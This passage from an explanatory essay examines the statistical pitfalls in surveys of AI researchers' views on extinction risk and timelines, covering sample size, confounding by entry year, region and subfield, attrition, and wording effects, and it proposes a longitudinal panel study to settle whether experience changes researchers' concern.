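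Comparing veterans with everyone else is harder still, because half of the 2023 respondents had been in their area for five years or less. If the number of people halves with every further five years of experience, one in 16, or about 6%, would have at least 20 years. That is 83 of the 1,321 people, and a gap between them and the rest would have to be about 16 percentage points to be detected reliably. Among the 655 people who answered the hundred-year wording, there would be 41 veterans, and the gap would have to be about 23 points. Comparing means uses more of the information in the answers, but the mean for the 83 veterans would still have to differ from everyone else's by about 7 points, and the overall mean was 16.2%.

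Inviting more people would add veterans only slowly, because most of the additional respondents would be newcomers too. It would be more efficient to seek out veterans and then weight their answers correctly in the totals.

Analysts who test many characteristics can also find effects that aren't real. The fullest model that Zhang and colleagues used to predict timelines had about 16 predictors. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one looked significant. Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their results would remain significant after Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. Even the effect of asking for years rather than probabilities would not, though it is almost certainly real because it also appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A correction strict enough to exclude false findings can also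 exclude real effects when the sample is small, so repeating the survey is the better check.

### Experience and year of entry

Everyone with 11 years of experience in 2023 entered the field in 2012. With data from a single survey, therefore, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of having worked for 11 years from the effect of having started in 2012.

Suppose the people who entered in 2023 put the risk of extinction at 20% on average, and the average falls by half a percentage point for each year of experience. Ines, an invented researcher who entered in 2012 and is typical of her year, therefore answers 14.5%. At least three histories could have led her there:

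| Explanation | Ines's estimate in 2012 | Ines's estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience calms people by half a point a year | 20% | 14.5% |
| Experience has no effect, but each new generation starts half a point higher | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Experience alarms people by half a point a year, but each new generation starts a full point higher | 9% | 14.5% |

The survey results would be identical in all three cases. In the third case, Ines has become more worried with every year of work, but an analyst comparing her with newcomers would conclude that experience makes people less worried.

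Generations could easily differ in this way. Ines would have trained when neural networks were starting to win image-recognition contests and few of her teachers discussed human extinction. Someone who entered the field in 2023 probably used ChatGPT before writing a first paper and saw famous researchers sign a statement about extinction.

Repeated surveys help but do not remove the problem. Ines had four years of experience in 2016, so her answers then could be compared with those of people who entered in 2019 and had four years in 2023. Both have the same experience, but they belong to different generations and have seen different news. Comparing Ines in 2016 with Ines in 2023 keeps the generation fixed, but seven years of news have passed along with seven years of work. In general, if a person's view is

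a × years in field + b × entry year + c × survey year,

then adding any number to a and b and subtracting it from c gives exactly the same predictions. To choose among the possibilities, an analyst needs outside information, such as a group of people who followed the same news without doing the work. The 2019 panel had no such group, and 49 matched timeline forecasts would have been too few in any case.

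### Region, gender and subfield

Experienced researchers also differ from newcomers in ways that have nothing to do with experience. Region is an obvious candidate, since respondents educated in Asia gave a higher median on the extinction question. Suppose 55% of them and 42% of everyone else answer at least 10%, and that 40% of newcomers but only 20% of veterans studied in Asia. Then the shares would be

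Newcomers: 0.40 × 55% + 0.60 × 42% = 47.2%

Veterans: 0.20 × 55% + 0.80 × 42% = 44.6%

even if experience had no effect. Region would create a gap of 2.6 percentage points, which is worth correcting but much smaller than the difference of almost 10 points between the longest-serving respondents and the whole 2023 sample. That difference also came from the question that assumes HLMI, on which respondents educated in Asia and in North America had the same median.

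Gender could skew comparisons between junior and senior researchers in either direction. Women in the 2023 survey expected extreme outcomes less than men did, but women in the NLP survey were about 14 points more likely than men to find an AI catastrophe plausible. If women made up 35% of junior NLP researchers and 15% of senior ones, that difference alone would make the junior group about 3 points more likely to find a catastrophe plausible.

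Subfield may matter more, and it is hard to separate from time in field. Someone who started a PhD in 1998 and moved to language models in 2019 had a 25-year career by 2023 but only four years in their current area. Among 2023 respondents with at least 20 years in their current field, 48.0% gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%. The share was 54.7% among those who had started a PhD by 2003, about 20 years before the survey. The difference may be because the second group includes people who changed areas. If so, lower concern is associated with staying in one area rather than with a long career, perhaps because people moved when they saw how fast the newer methods were improving. The groups may be too small to support this explanation, but it would fit the results for citations and PhD dates, which hardly differed from the average.

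In small polls, the groups being compared often differ in several of these ways at once. Müller and Bostrom note that the United States was strongly represented among their most-cited authors, so a difference in views between these authors and the Greek researchers could come from eminence, age or country.

Statistical adjustment can remove some of this if the team recorded the right characteristics, but adjusting for everything available can make the estimate worse. If years of practical work lead people to read about AI safety, and the reading makes them worried, comparing only people who are equally familiar with AI safety will remove part of the effect of experience. Adjusting for place of work poses a similar problem, since people may choose an employer because of their views on risk.

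### People who leave

Because AI Impacts samples recent authors, the veterans it reaches are those who kept publishing, and their views may have affected whether they did.

Imagine that 1,000 people entered machine learning in 2003 and that 400 of them were worried about AI. Nobody ever changed their mind. Twenty years later, 10% of the worried people still publish at the main conferences, because many of the rest moved into policy or left in protest. Of the 600 who were not worried, 20% still publish. A survey team can therefore reach 40 worried veterans and 120 others:

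40 / (40 + 120) = 25%

If 40% of each generation was worried at the start, but worried researchers left the field at a higher rate and only 25% of the remaining veterans are worried, the survey will show concern falling from 40% to 25% with experience. It would show concern rising with experience if more sceptics had left instead, for instance because they had concluded that AI research was going nowhere.

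Conference samples also miss researchers who stop publishing but still work in AI. An engineer who joins a leading laboratory may spend ten years on models whose details the company keeps secret, while a professor's name still appears on students' papers. The samples therefore favour veterans in universities over those with the most hands-on experience of current systems, who are the people Sanders's claim is about. The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale within a company, since a survey of Anthropic's staff a month after Jacob Coxon resigned would have missed him.

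### Wording

Question wording can change answers by more than most plausible effects of experience. The 2023 survey included a question about HLMI and, for some respondents, one about when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since HLMI covers every task and occupations consist of tasks, the two should come at about the same time. The combined forecasts gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain the gap of almost 70 years. Respondents considered several specific jobs before the question about full automation, and only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

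For extinction, the most extreme example comes from a study of college graduates by Karger and colleagues. Some participants saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were lower than the other participants' estimates by a factor of nearly a million.

AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents would do the same. It argues that someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also points out that many respondents gave answers well above 10%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express tiny probabilities. These arguments are sensible, but a randomized test with AI researchers would be more convincing and would be easy to add to the next survey.

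Random assignment helps when comparing veterans and newcomers within one survey, because both groups are equally likely to see each wording. It does not correct for differences in questions between surveys, or for a wording that affects the two groups differently. The hundred-year wording would affect them differently if veterans expected HLMI later than newcomers do.

Respondents' habits can add to the problem. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists several, including the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of one's real opinion and the tendency to give an answer that is merely good enough. A professor with ten minutes between meetings may type "5%" for want of time to think of a better number. Such answers hide real differences. If only half of the variation in answers reflects stable opinions and the rest is noise, a true correlation of −0.20 between experience and estimated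 risk will appear as

−0.20 × √0.5 ≈ −0.14,

and a team will need about twice as many people to detect it.

### A study that could answer the question

The most useful design would follow people from the start of their careers. Suppose a team recruits 1,100 people as they begin a doctorate or a first job in machine learning, and another 1,100 beginning in subjects such as physics or statistics who will read the same news but not build AI systems. Everyone answers the plain extinction question on entry, after five years and after ten. They also estimate separately how likely HLMI is to arrive and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. The effect of working in AI is then

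(change among AI researchers) − (change in the comparison group).

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of news if news affects both groups equally. As in any panel, differences in generation, gender and place of education cancel out unless they also affect how people's views change.

The numbers are manageable. In 2023 the answers to the plain wording had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If a person's answers five years apart have a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation of the change is

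23 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)) ≈ 17.8 points,

and about 550 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 3 points with 80% power. Starting with 1,100 allows half of them to drop out. At $50 per questionnaire, three rounds would cost at most $330,000 in payments, compared with roughly $100,000 for one wave of the AI Impacts survey.

The team would have to keep contacting people after they left AI, stopped publishing or joined a leading laboratory, because their views may have changed most. It would record each person's hands-on work, workplace and familiarity with AI safety in every round, because years of experience alone cannot distinguish Brooks's claim from Sanders's. Recruiting a new group every five years would show whether later generations start out more worried.

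To measure non-response bias, the team could offer a random tenth of the people it invites far more than $50, an idea AI Impacts raises. If 45% of them took part instead of 15%, and their estimates were no different, non-response bias would be much less of a worry. If 41% of respondents held a view, the possible range for its share among everyone invited would also narrow, from between 6% and 91% to between 18% and 73%.

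Even with this design, people who choose machine learning may respond differently to the same news than people who choose physics, because the two groups differ to begin with. A lottery would solve this problem for hands-on work. Laboratories and universities often have more good applicants for research placements than places. If they filled the last few places at random, a team could compare the later estimates of applicants who won a place with those of applicants who didn't. The study might need a few hundred places spread over several years. Because placements last only months, it could test the effect of contact with the newest models but not the effect of a long career.

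AI Impacts may already have a small panel on extinction risk, if its records allow it to match repeat respondents' answers across years. It asked the plain extinction question in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and it presumes that some people remember taking its survey in an earlier year.
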